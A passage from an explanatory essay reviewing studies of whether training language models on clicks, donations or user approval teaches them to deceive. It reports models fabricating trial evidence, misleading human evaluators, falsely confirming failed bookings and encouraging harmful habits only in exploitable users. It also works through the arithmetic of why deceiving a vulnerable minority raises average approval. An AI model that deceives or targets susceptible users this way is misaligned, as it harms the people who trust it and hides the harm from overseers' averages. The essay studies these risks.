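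The training data came from an older tool that let advertisers test several texts they had written themselves. Jiang and colleagues collected about 7 million pairs of ads that had the same image, title and targeting criteria and differed only in their main text. Every ad had at least 2,000 views. In each pair, the text with the higher click-through rate counted as the winner. A reward model trained on these pairs picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen in training. A reward model trained on the click-through rates themselves was worse at ordering similar texts.

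They then used reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small model by current standards, which Meta had already trained to imitate well-written ads. They added a length penalty to the objective above because the model tended to write ads that were too long. As training continued, the reward model's scores kept rising, but after a while the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking, and it happens when the language model exploits errors in the reward model. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose an earlier version of the model, with the help of a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgements.

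The trial ran for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States, who created about 640,000 ad variations. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or the imitation model without reinforcement learning. Click-through was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama (*p* = 0.0296), a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3% of views. The *p*-value means that if the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or about twice the estimate. Total clicks divided by total views, without adjustment for differences between advertisers, was 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama.

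Better wording may not account for all of the gain. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, an average of about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, but they did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But Meta's system favours the versions that perform best, so having more versions to choose from could also have produced some of the additional clicks. The trial compared two tools as advertisers used them, and AdLlama did better.

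AdLlama is strong evidence that a system can learn from people's reactions to write ads that get more clicks, but the study did not measure whether those ads mislead anyone. Jiang and colleagues did not report whether AdLlama's ads contained more or fewer false claims than the imitation model's. Advertisers had to select each text before it ran, so they could reject a false claim about their own product or keep one they liked. All five researchers were current or former Meta employees.

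### How a weak predictor can still help

A reward model with 57% accuracy was useful, even though guessing would get 50%, partly because the figure understates how good the model is. An ad with 2,000 views and a click-through rate of 3% gets 60 clicks on average, but chance can easily move that number by eight in either direction. If one ad has a true rate of 3% and another has 3.3%, the worse ad will get more clicks almost 30% of the time after 2,000 views each. Even a model that always picked the better ad would appear to be right in only about 70% of such pairs.

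The other reason is that the system can apply a small advantage many times. Suppose a model writes 100 appeals whose true success rates have a standard deviation equal to 10% of their average (an invented figure). If the true rates and the reward model's scores both follow bell curves, an accuracy of 57% on pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 between them. The best of 100 random draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so picking the appeal with the highest score would raise the expected success rate by about 0.22 × 2.5 × 10%, or 5.5%. A perfect predictor would raise it by 25%. Reinforcement learning uses a different method, but it also shifts the output towards texts that score well.

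A reward model's usefulness also depends on more than its accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows, with a proof and experiments, that a more accurate reward model can be less effective for training. If it gives nearly the same score to everything a particular language model writes, the language model improves slowly, however accurate the small differences in score are. A reward model can also work well for one language model and badly for another. So we can't infer much from 57% accuracy alone about how far training could go.

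### Finding out which part of a message worked

A charity's appeal may contain a photograph, a child's story, a deadline and the promise of a matching gift, but the charity learns only whether each reader gave. Credit assignment is the problem of dividing the credit for a result among the things that led to it. It is hard in persuasion because one argument can combine several strategies, each of which may stir different emotions, as Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues point out in *Must Read* (2025), their survey of research on persuasion and computers.

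One solution is to vary the parts independently. The charity could decide at random for each reader whether to include the photograph, the deadline and the matching gift. This gives eight combinations, and with 16,300 readers, about 8,150 would see each element and the rest would not. The charity could then detect a one-point difference (from 5% to 6%) for every element using the same readers, whereas three separate tests would need 48,900. This works well if each element has roughly the same effect whatever else is in the email. If the deadline works only alongside the matching gift, its average effect will be misleading. To detect an interaction of one point, the charity would need about four times as many readers.

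Reinforcement learning does something similar less systematically. It rewards or penalizes a whole text, including its useless words, but those words appear in bad texts about as often as in good ones, so their rewards and penalties tend to cancel out over many texts. Wang and colleagues apply penalties for blacklisted words and overused phrases to those words alone, but they spread the reward for predicted sales over the entire ad because they know of no reliable way to divide it among the words.

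A program can learn faster from written feedback, because one donor's remark about the deadline may contain information that the program would otherwise need thousands of donations to obtain. *Interactor* (2026) describes a system for search ads in which language models judge each ad and explain what to improve in the next draft. These models check the ad against business rules, but feedback could also come from the audience. In their competition experiments, Batu El and James Zou used the written thoughts of simulated audiences, which were language models playing the readers. But people often don't know why they acted as they did, so the program would still have to test their explanations against donations.

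In a conversation, a system can also receive a reward after each turn, based for instance on how far the person's belief has moved, instead of at the end, based on whether she donates. If she warms to the charity right after the system mentions the matching donor, that turn receives most of the credit. But a friendly opening may make that later turn succeed without having any measurable effect at the time, so a system that measured only immediate changes would undervalue it.

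### Separating correlation from cause

If the charity has always sent appeals with deadlines in December, when people give more, a program trained on its old emails without a randomised test might attribute the extra donations to the deadlines. Randomisation removes this problem only if the people who see each message are comparable, and on advertising platforms they often aren't. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) shows that platforms deliver different ads to different mixes of users even during a test, so the results combine the effect of the ad with the effect of the targeting.

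Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common this is. Meta assigns users at random to one ad or another, but its software then chooses which of them see the ad, based on who seems likely to respond. In 181,890 A/B tests, 22% of the comparisons of user characteristics between the two audiences showed a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204 "lift" tests, which compare users eligible to see a campaign with a control group that cannot see it, only 0.16% did. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, and they say the difference is deliberate, because advertisers want to know how an ad will do with the targeting it will have in practice. Only three A/B tests in the sample were set up in a way that should minimise the problem,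 and their audiences were balanced.

The ads in each pair of AdLlama's training data had the same targeting criteria, but they could still have reached different audiences if Meta's software directs each text to the people most likely to click on it. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks to the text, but some of it may come from the audience. In that case, the reward model learned partly which texts Meta's software shows to people who are likely to click. The ten-week trial does not have this flaw in the same form, because Meta assigned the models to advertisers at random. The choice of model therefore caused the rise in clicks, whether through the wording, the delivery or the number of variations.

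The distinction may not matter to a company that will keep using the same delivery system, but it matters more for a claim about deception. Even a perfect randomised test of the midnight email would show only that the email caused more giving. To find out whether the matching offer was responsible, the charity would have to compare two emails that differ only in that sentence. Even if the sentence did raise more money, an offer backed by a real donor might have raised just as much. The program would have learned that matching offers work, and it would be as likely to use a fictitious one as a real one, because nothing in its data distinguishes them.

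### Clicks and lasting persuasion

Someone who clicks on an ad may already have been planning to buy, or may leave the next page within seconds. Upworthy's readers had seen only the headline, and sometimes a picture, when they clicked, so a headline could win its test even if the article disappointed everyone who opened it. Jiang and colleagues consider purchases the true goal, but say they used clicks as a stand-in because purchases are too rare to give a stable signal.

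Wang and colleagues used data on sales and other "conversions" (actions that the advertiser wants) at Baidu. Their reward model predicts how often an ad will lead to both a click and a conversion, and in live testing their full system raised this rate by 9.19% over the company's older one. They also trained simpler versions. When they added the conversion reward to a version that had rewards only for length and format, its predicted conversion score rose from 0.128 to 0.450, but its score for "semantic quality" fell from 0.881 to 0.658. Semantic quality combines factual correctness, relevance to the product and avoidance of risky content such as exaggerated or misleading claims. The combined score doesn't show which of these got worse, so the ads may have become less relevant rather than more misleading. When Wang and colleagues included semantic quality in the reward, the semantic quality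 score rose to 0.935 and the predicted conversion score dropped to 0.184.

Clicks and conversions don't show what a person believes a month later. People also tire of ads they have seen too often, so an appeal that works now may soon stop working. The system behind *Interactor* keeps up by retraining its click predictor every day, which suits outcomes that arrive within a day. The charity could reward emails whose donors are still giving a year later, so that a later discovery of the fictitious donor would count against the midnight email, but its program would then have to wait a year for the results of each round.

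## Why training for success can favour deception

A false claim that raises money before donors find out it is false can score well, and training can then lead the model to make such claims more often. The size of the increase depends on how well these claims score compared with honest appeals, how often the model made them before training, and how strongly the training penalises changes in the model's behaviour.

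### How selection multiplies a small share

As described earlier, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(*r*/β) and then rescales the results. This follows because, at the best possible balance between reward and penalty, moving a little probability from one text to another brings no improvement. That is true only if

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

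has the same value for every text *y* that the model might write in response to the request *x*. Rearranging gives

π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, 2% of the original model's appeals are deceptive, and each scores 1 point higher than the honest ones, which all score the same. Before training, the odds of a deceptive appeal are 2 to 98. With β at 0.5, training multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, and the deceptive share rises to 13%. With β at 0.25, it multiplies them by e⁴, or about 55, and the share rises to 53%. The share rises further in the second case because a lower β weakens the penalty for change, even though the deceptive appeals are equally effective in both cases.

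| Score of deceptive appeals, compared with honest ones | Share before training | Share after, β = 0.5 | Share after, β = 0.25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 1 higher | 2% | 13% | 53% |
| All the same | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| All 1 lower | 2% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| Half 1 higher, half 1 lower | 2% | 7% | 36% |

Whether training increases deception depends on how deceptive appeals score on the recorded outcome. If they score worse than honest appeals, training removes them. But they can spread even when their average score is no higher, as the last row of the table shows, because the successful ones become more common while the failures disappear. Deception increases exactly when the average of e^(*r*/β) is higher for deceptive appeals than for honest ones.

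The score also depends on how many readers see through the claim in time. If a false claim adds 1 to the score when a reader believes it and subtracts 4 when she doesn't, it raises the score on average only if fewer than one reader in five sees through it.

The formula describes the result of ideal training. Developers usually stop sooner, and a model cannot learn from a false claim it never generates during training. Experiments are needed to determine whether deception increases a model's reward and whether real training teaches models to deceive.

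### An experiment with Old Bailey trials

Wei and colleagues' experiment, in which fabrications multiplied, used records of criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In each game, one language model acted as prosecutor and another as juror. The prosecutor had a list of evidence that the juror could not see, and argued for conviction over three rounds. After each round, the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models from Alibaba, and the juror was a larger model from the same family. Training took 100 steps on 1,121 cases, with another 100 cases kept for testing.

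The reward was the rise in the probability of guilt the juror assigned over the game, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The prompt instructed the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward included nothing for honesty. The fixed list made fabrications fairly easy to identify. If the prosecutor cited a witness, object, document, date or number that appeared neither on the list nor in the description of the charge, the prosecutor had made it up.

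Qwen3-4B raised the probability of guilt given by a "stubborn" juror, which started at 10%, by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after. Qwen3-8B raised it by 37 points before training and 86 after. During training, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end, almost every game against the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% of games when the model trained against a neutral juror that started at 50%. In a case about a stolen bag, the trained Qwen3-4B cited a handwritten note that was not in the evidence and surveillance video from a pub. The trained models also fabricated more in two tasks they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

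The penalty for change was weak, with a coefficient of 0.01. If the selection formula applied exactly, raising the juror's final probability by 5 percentage points would multiply a tactic's odds by e⁵, or about 148, taking it from 2% of arguments to 75%. A run of 100 steps might not get that far, and the training method rescales rewards, as Baidu's does. But with a coefficient this low, small advantages can still grow a lot.

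### Which tactics paid

Wei and colleagues then recorded which of 42 persuasion tactics appeared in each of 8,800 games against the stubborn juror, and calculated how each tactic correlated with success. Because some cases have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better arguments, they first removed the average differences between cases and between combinations of model and prompt.

The tactics most strongly associated with a high final probability of guilt included distorting a real piece of evidence, telling the juror what to believe and presenting false information. Training had increased the use of these three the most. Some honest tactics, including logical argument, also had a positive association. Because the reward did not distinguish between honest and deceptive tactics, training could favour whichever successful tactics were easiest to find.

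These correlations don't show that the false claims themselves swayed the juror, because the arguments in games with an invented witness may also have been more detailed or forceful.

The results also depend on which tactics count as dishonest. Wei and colleagues class 31 of the 42 tactics as acceptable, including time pressure, creating a sense of shortage, and appeals to guilt, fear and anger. By their standard, the charity's midnight deadline would be acceptable and only the fictitious donor would count as dishonest. Their totals therefore leave out much of what some philosophers would call manipulation.

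### Lies and failures of recognition

When a model fabricates evidence, Wei and colleagues call it deception if the model can identify the evidence as false, and hallucination if it cannot. To tell which was happening, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each of the start, middle and end of training, then asked the models from each stage whether the claims were true. One version of the question gave the model the case and the evidence. The other replayed the trial until just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt and require a truthful answer for the record.

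As training for persuasion progressed, the fabricated claims became easier to recognise as false, but the models became worse at recognising them. This training seems to have caused both changes. All the models made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of the trial.

Wei and colleagues conclude that both deception and hallucination contributed. The test can't separate the two perfectly, since a model that wrongly vouches for a claim mid-trial may still be playing the prosecutor. The reward depended only on what the juror came to believe, so the difference didn't affect it.

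### The simulated juror and the automated judge

The juror's instructions warned that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but also said that whatever the prosecutor revealed was true, so believing an invented witness was the correct response and not a sign of unusual gullibility. The stubborn juror was also instructed to demand decisive, specific and corroborated proof, which made it sceptical of weak evidence but not of false evidence. This may be why the models fabricated more against it, since a model can invent proof as decisive as the juror demands. After training, the stubborn juror's average probability of guilt reached 96%, so anachronisms like the surveillance video cannot have weakened the models' case much.

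In a real trial, a defence lawyer would ask to see the video, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often real jurors would fall for fabricated evidence. It is more relevant to audiences that cannot check the speaker's claims, such as donors who cannot inspect a charity's accounts. The trade-off between persuasion and misconduct looked similar when DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another developer, played the stubborn juror.

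A second objection is that a language model also counted the dishonest tactics, and may have miscounted them. Human annotators reviewed its labels for 30 games and agreed with 95% of them, or 91% for the six most common dishonest tactics. Corrected for chance agreement, the scores were 0.81 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect. But the annotators were checking the model's labels rather than labelling the games from scratch, which may have raised the agreement. More importantly, the 30 games came from untrained models and from models trained with penalties for dishonest tactics. None came from the models trained on belief alone, which produced the main result. Nobody checked the counting model's accuracy on those models' games, although it would have to be much lower there to account for a sixfold increase.

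### Competition for customers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found smaller and more mixed effects. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then chose between them 20 times, each time playing a different person based on a short biography.

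One training method taught the model to imitate the versions that the majority preferred. The other also taught it to predict what the simulated people wrote about each version. A larger model, GPT-4o, then judged whether texts on new products, candidates and articles were misleading. The table shows the share it flagged as misleading, with the relative change in brackets.

| Measure and model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
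|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misrepresentation in sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| Misrepresentation in sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Disinformation in elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| Disinformation in elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Disinformation on social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
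| Disinformation on social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

The relative changes can make rare events sound common. The 57% increase in misrepresentation is a rise from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. That version of Qwen also won only 50.08% of its contests against the untrained model, so the extra misrepresentation came with almost no gain in its success rate. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from versions of Llama trained by different methods.

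Qwen's social media posts fit the premise best. The version trained on choices and comments won 57.5% of its contests, and its rate of disinformation nearly tripled. El and Zou give an example from a model trained this way, a post that reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the source article said at least 78. Llama also became more successful on social media, winning between 52% and 53% of its contests, but its disinformation fell, so training for approval can evidently reduce false claims too.

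El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income, and urban or rural residence. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populist language in campaign speeches by 19%, but disinformation in elections did not change. On social media, disinformation rose by 77% for one version of Qwen and fell for the other three trained models. If changing the simulated audience can reverse a result, switching to real people could too. El and Zou note that real users have outside knowledge and might punish fabrications.

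The automated judge's errors matter more here than in the Old Bailey experiment because the behaviour is so rare. On 20 examples used to test for misrepresentation, half of them positive, GPT-4o and human annotators agreed on 18. Such a small, balanced sample can't rule out a false-alarm rate of half a percent, which alone would account for more than half of the Qwen pitches flagged before training and about a fifth of the Llama ones. The test for disinformation was also crude. It checked for numbers that were not in the source, so it would flag a correct figure that the model had added and miss a lie without numbers.

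El and Zou also tested some of the sales pitches, covering 49 products, on 38 people. In each comparison, a participant saw one pitch from the original Llama and one from the version trained on choices and comments, and picked the one that would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The reported *p*-value of 0.00016 treats these choices as independent, but each person made about 25 of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

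The test is evidence that a model can learn from a simulated audience to write pitches that real people prefer. It does not show that people preferred deceptive pitches, because El and Zou did not compare misleading pitches with accurate ones. At the trained model's misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have been misleading, too few to explain the result.

### Human evaluators who approved wrong answers

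An earlier experiment measured directly whether people believed false answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which chatbot developers use to train models on human approval. They trained one model to choose between two answers to questions about long stories and argue for its choice, and another to write computer programs. They trained the question-answering model in separate runs with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from general preferences between chatbot replies. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, which approximated how the evaluators checked code.

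They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. Each person judging answers saw the story, the two answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

Training raised evaluators' approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but barely changed how often the output was correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the reward model trained on similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. For wrong programs, the share rose by about 18 points. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or fabricated evidence and wrote programs that were harder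 to read and passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong.

The models are now several generations old, and the experiment has serious faults. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the code for the question task and finds that it cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model did not have enough information to find the right answer. The reward models did not receive the story, so they could only reward an argument for sounding right.

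Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, the full stories and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so it is unknown how often people would have accepted the corrected model's mistakes. In their article for ICLR Blogposts, they accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' approval. But they doubt that the original experiment shows how much standard training with paid evaluators creates such incentives.

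The faults matter less for a case like the charity's. A chatbot developer would normally give the reward model enough information to recognise a correct answer, and when it had that information, being right became the easier way to score well. Donations contain no information about whether the midnight donor exists, and lengthening an input can't fix that. The original set-up was probably a poor imitation of chatbot training, but it resembles training on the reactions of people who can't check what they read.

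### Political conversations with real participants

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of persuasion on people for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In the study, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked about a political issue with one of 19 language models that had been instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Another model, with access to web search, rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings of a sample had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

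One part of the study used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move the participant's opinion. At every turn, a language model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Although the language model stayed the same, picking the top-scoring draft can make a rare kind of reply much more common. In a hypothetical case where 2% of drafts were deceptive and the reward model always preferred them, the system would send a deceptive reply in 22% of turns with 12 drafts per turn, and in 33% with 20.

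For the two open Llama models in the experiment, selecting replies this way increased persuasion by 2.32 points on the opinion scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The smaller Llama model became about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain in persuasion was smaller for commercial models, averaging 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts were more alike.

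When Hackenburg and colleagues instead trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 percentage points and persuasion did not change significantly. El and Zou's models also learned by imitating successful examples, but most became less accurate, so the training method alone does not determine whether accuracy rises or falls.

Of eight prompts, the most persuasive was an instruction to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts that led models to make more factual claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. But the strongest models were less accurate when they made more claims. Under the facts prompt, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62%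 of them were accurate. Under other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

The combination of model, prompt and training that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across conditions. The models also made more claims per conversation (22.1 instead of 5.6), and a larger share of those claims were inaccurate (29.7% instead of 16.0%). This amounts to more than six inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

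The false claims themselves may not have persuaded people. One prompt told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points compared with the ordinary facts prompt, but persuasion did not improve (the estimated change was −0.73 points, *p* = 0.157). Conditions with more inaccurate claims also weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They therefore lean towards the view that inaccuracy was a by-product of including more information. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the instruction to fabricate changed accuracy only a little. The number of claims may not fully explain the persuasion either. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain.

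If inaccuracy is a by-product, a system could in principle stay persuasive without the falsehoods. But training on persuasion alone wouldn't remove them, because it would select information-packed replies along with any errors they contained. The study measured opinions about policies, not beliefs about individual claims, so it does not show how often inaccurate claims deceived people.

### When honest appeals compete with deceptive ones

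These results support a third objection, that honest information often persuades best, so training should favour honesty. In the political conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, and the most persuasive single prompt was to emphasise facts. Logical argument was also associated with success at the Old Bailey.

The selection formula shows how far this helps. In the earlier example, 2% of appeals are deceptive and score 1 higher than ordinary ones. If another 20% are honest, full of relevant facts and also score 1 higher, then with β at 0.25 the deceptive share rises to 8.5% instead of 53%, because the factual appeals gain most of the share that ordinary ones lose. But there are still only ten factual appeals for every deceptive one however long training continues, since training multiplies both by the same amount.

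If the factual appeals score 1.2 higher instead of 1, the deceptive share still doubles, to about 4%, when β is 0.25. It falls below its starting level only with a weaker penalty, reaching 1.3% when β is 0.1. Deception therefore declines only if honest information outscores it by some margin and training selects hard enough.

Whether training favours deception also depends on which honest appeals are available. A prosecutor with strong evidence can win by presenting it, but one with weak evidence gains little from accuracy if the reward depends only on what the juror believes. A charity with a real matching donor could write an honest midnight email that works as well as the false one. The charity in the example has no such donor, so it can't say anything true about matching gifts that would work as well as the lie.

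## Learning which people an appeal works on

A false matching offer may raise money from some readers and put others off. The charity's program would raise the most money by sending the lie only to readers who would fall for it and honest emails to everyone else, if it could tell them apart. The fourth premise is that people differ in this way and that a system can detect and use the differences. Some differences, such as mood, can change within a conversation, while others, such as personality, knowledge and a habit of trusting advice, last for years.

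### Susceptibility and willingness to give

A person is susceptible to an appeal to the extent that it changes what she believes or does, compared with another message or none. For people of type *x*, this is

average outcome for *x* with the appeal − average outcome for *x* with the other message.

This is easy to confuse with being likely to give. The table uses invented figures for two kinds of people on the charity's list.

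| | Give after an ordinary email | Give after the midnight email | Susceptibility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Regular donors | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Lapsed donors | 1% | 3% | 2 points |

A program that looked for people who gave after the midnight email would pick out the regular donors, who gave more than three times as often as the lapsed ones. But if each group has 10,000 people, all 1,000 of the regular donors' gifts would have come without the email's false offer, while 200 of the lapsed donors' 300 gifts came because of it. Similarly, a program that looked for users who approved of a chatbot's deceptive replies would pick out those who give nearly every reply a thumbs-up, even though they approve of deceptive replies no more often than honest ones.

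Nobody can measure one person's susceptibility directly, because she can't give a first response to two versions of the charity's email. The program has to randomly assign different emails to similar people and compare their average responses, so it learns only how susceptible that kind of person is. The emails must differ only in the false claim for the program to learn the effect of the lie itself.

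### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to treat susceptible people differently. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft. In the second, an assistant tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

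A second language model played the users and rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to write more like the first group and less like the second, then repeated the process with the new version.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant learned to confirm bookings that had failed, because users tended to rate it badly when it mentioned the error. Sometimes it talked the user out of the trip instead, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. The political chatbot agreed with even the most extreme views. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of risky choices, although this setting was unrealistic in that simulated users who made the harmful choice had a good experience and rated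 later replies more highly.

The false booking confirmations support the third premise, that some of what works is deceptive, but they don't depend on differences between users, because no user could see the error. Differences matter more in therapy, where many real users would prefer a hard truth to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into exploitable users, who rewarded the chatbot for endorsing their harmful habits, and users who did not. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while responding appropriately to nearly everyone else.

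The method of selecting conversations may have helped the system learn which people an appeal works on, because it could give a small minority of users a large influence on training. If harmful replies to the exploitable 2% of users earned the highest ratings, those conversations could make up almost a third of the top-rated sixteenth.

### How the model recognised exploitable users

The chatbot could identify exploitable users only from the text of the conversation, with no labels or separate database of profiles. In the main experiment, however, the first message included background notes on the user's age, job, history and character traits. These notes nearly revealed which users were exploitable, because the traits implied that those users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

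Williams and colleagues recognised the problem and tried other cues, this time with exploitable users as half of the population. In one version, they removed gullibility from the notes and had exploitable users like red and the others like blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned from the notes on gullibility. It could therefore learn whom to target from a cue that correlated with the ratings, even if that cue had nothing to do with what makes a person vulnerable.

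Two versions removed the notes, so the chatbot had to judge users by what they wrote about themselves. It learned quickly when the wording made the difference between the two kinds of user fairly clear. When the difference was subtle, it struggled with a single message but succeeded after two. In the hardest version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so only their later replies could distinguish them. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others. These experiments show that a model can pick up cues from ordinary conversation, but they don't show that it could find a 2% minority that way.

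The harm labels may also exaggerate how differently the chatbot treated the two groups on milder topics. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the conversations, often labelled encouragement of milder habits such as overspending as harmful only when it had information that the user was gullible, as it did in the main experiment. For the most harmful topics, the rate of harm among exploitable users still reached 100% without the notes. Williams and colleagues also tested a trained chatbot on two copies of the same user with different character traits, and its behaviour changed with the traits.

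Targeting made the harm harder to notice. The chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. If the harmful behaviour appears only with certain users, a general test would probably miss it, because few of the test's messages resemble theirs. Filters on the training data had mixed results.

The users were all simulated. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly releasing such chatbots to collect people's ratings would have been expensive and perhaps unethical. They argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real users would give ratings like the simulated ones. That seems plausible, but the simulated users' instructions divided them into two clear types. Real people vary by degrees, rate inconsistently and may give few clues about how they will react, so a real system would have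 more trouble finding the exploitable ones.

### Why targeting a small minority pays

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable. Honest replies please 40% of vulnerable users and 70% of everyone else, while deceptive replies please 90% of vulnerable users and 20% of everyone else.

| | Approval among the vulnerable 2% | Approval among the other 98% | Average approval |
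|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest with everyone | 40% | 70% | 69.4% |
| Deceptive with everyone | 90% | 20% | 21.4% |
| Deceptive only with vulnerable users | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

Deceiving every user would sharply lower the average approval rate, but deceiving only the vulnerable ones gives the highest rate of the three strategies. Among 10,000 users, it adds 100 approvals, all from the 200 who are vulnerable. A developer who tracked only the average would see it rise by one percentage point.

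The selection formula given earlier, in which training multiplies the probability of each text by e^(*r*/β), applies separately to each request. If the request shows what kind of user wrote it, training can make the model more deceptive toward some users and less deceptive toward others. Suppose the reward is the chance of approval, from 0 to 1, β is 0.1, and 2% of the original model's replies are deceptive. For vulnerable users, a deceptive reply scores 0.5 higher than an honest one, so ideal training raises the deceptive share from 2% to 75%. For other users it scores 0.5 lower, and the share falls to about one reply in 7,000. The proportion of vulnerable users does not enter the calculation, but it matters in practice because the model has few examples to learn from if such users are rare in training.

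Training on users' ratings differs from training on the judgements of paid evaluators because a user's messages reveal something about the person who will rate the reply. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the evaluator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only the tricks that work on evaluators on average.

The calculation assumes that the system never mistakes one kind of user for another. In this example, deceiving a vulnerable user gains 50 points of approval and deceiving anyone else loses 50, so deception raises expected approval only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. A detector like the one in the distress example, which classifies 80% of each group correctly, would flag 160 vulnerable people and 1,960 others among 10,000 users. Deceiving everyone it flagged would reduce average approval from 69.4% to 60.4%. To avoid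 lowering average approval while still catching 80% of the vulnerable users, the detector would have to flag no more than about 1.6% of the others.

By that standard, the chatbot that saw identical opening messages was far too inaccurate. It could behave harmfully with 20% of ordinary users and still gain overall because half of the population was exploitable. Williams and colleagues expect that its behaviour would change if exploitable users were rarer, because the same clue would then be more likely to come from an ordinary user.

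Mistakes cost less in fundraising. In general, deception pays when the probability that a person is susceptible exceeds

loss from deceiving someone else / (gain from deceiving a susceptible person + loss from deceiving someone else).

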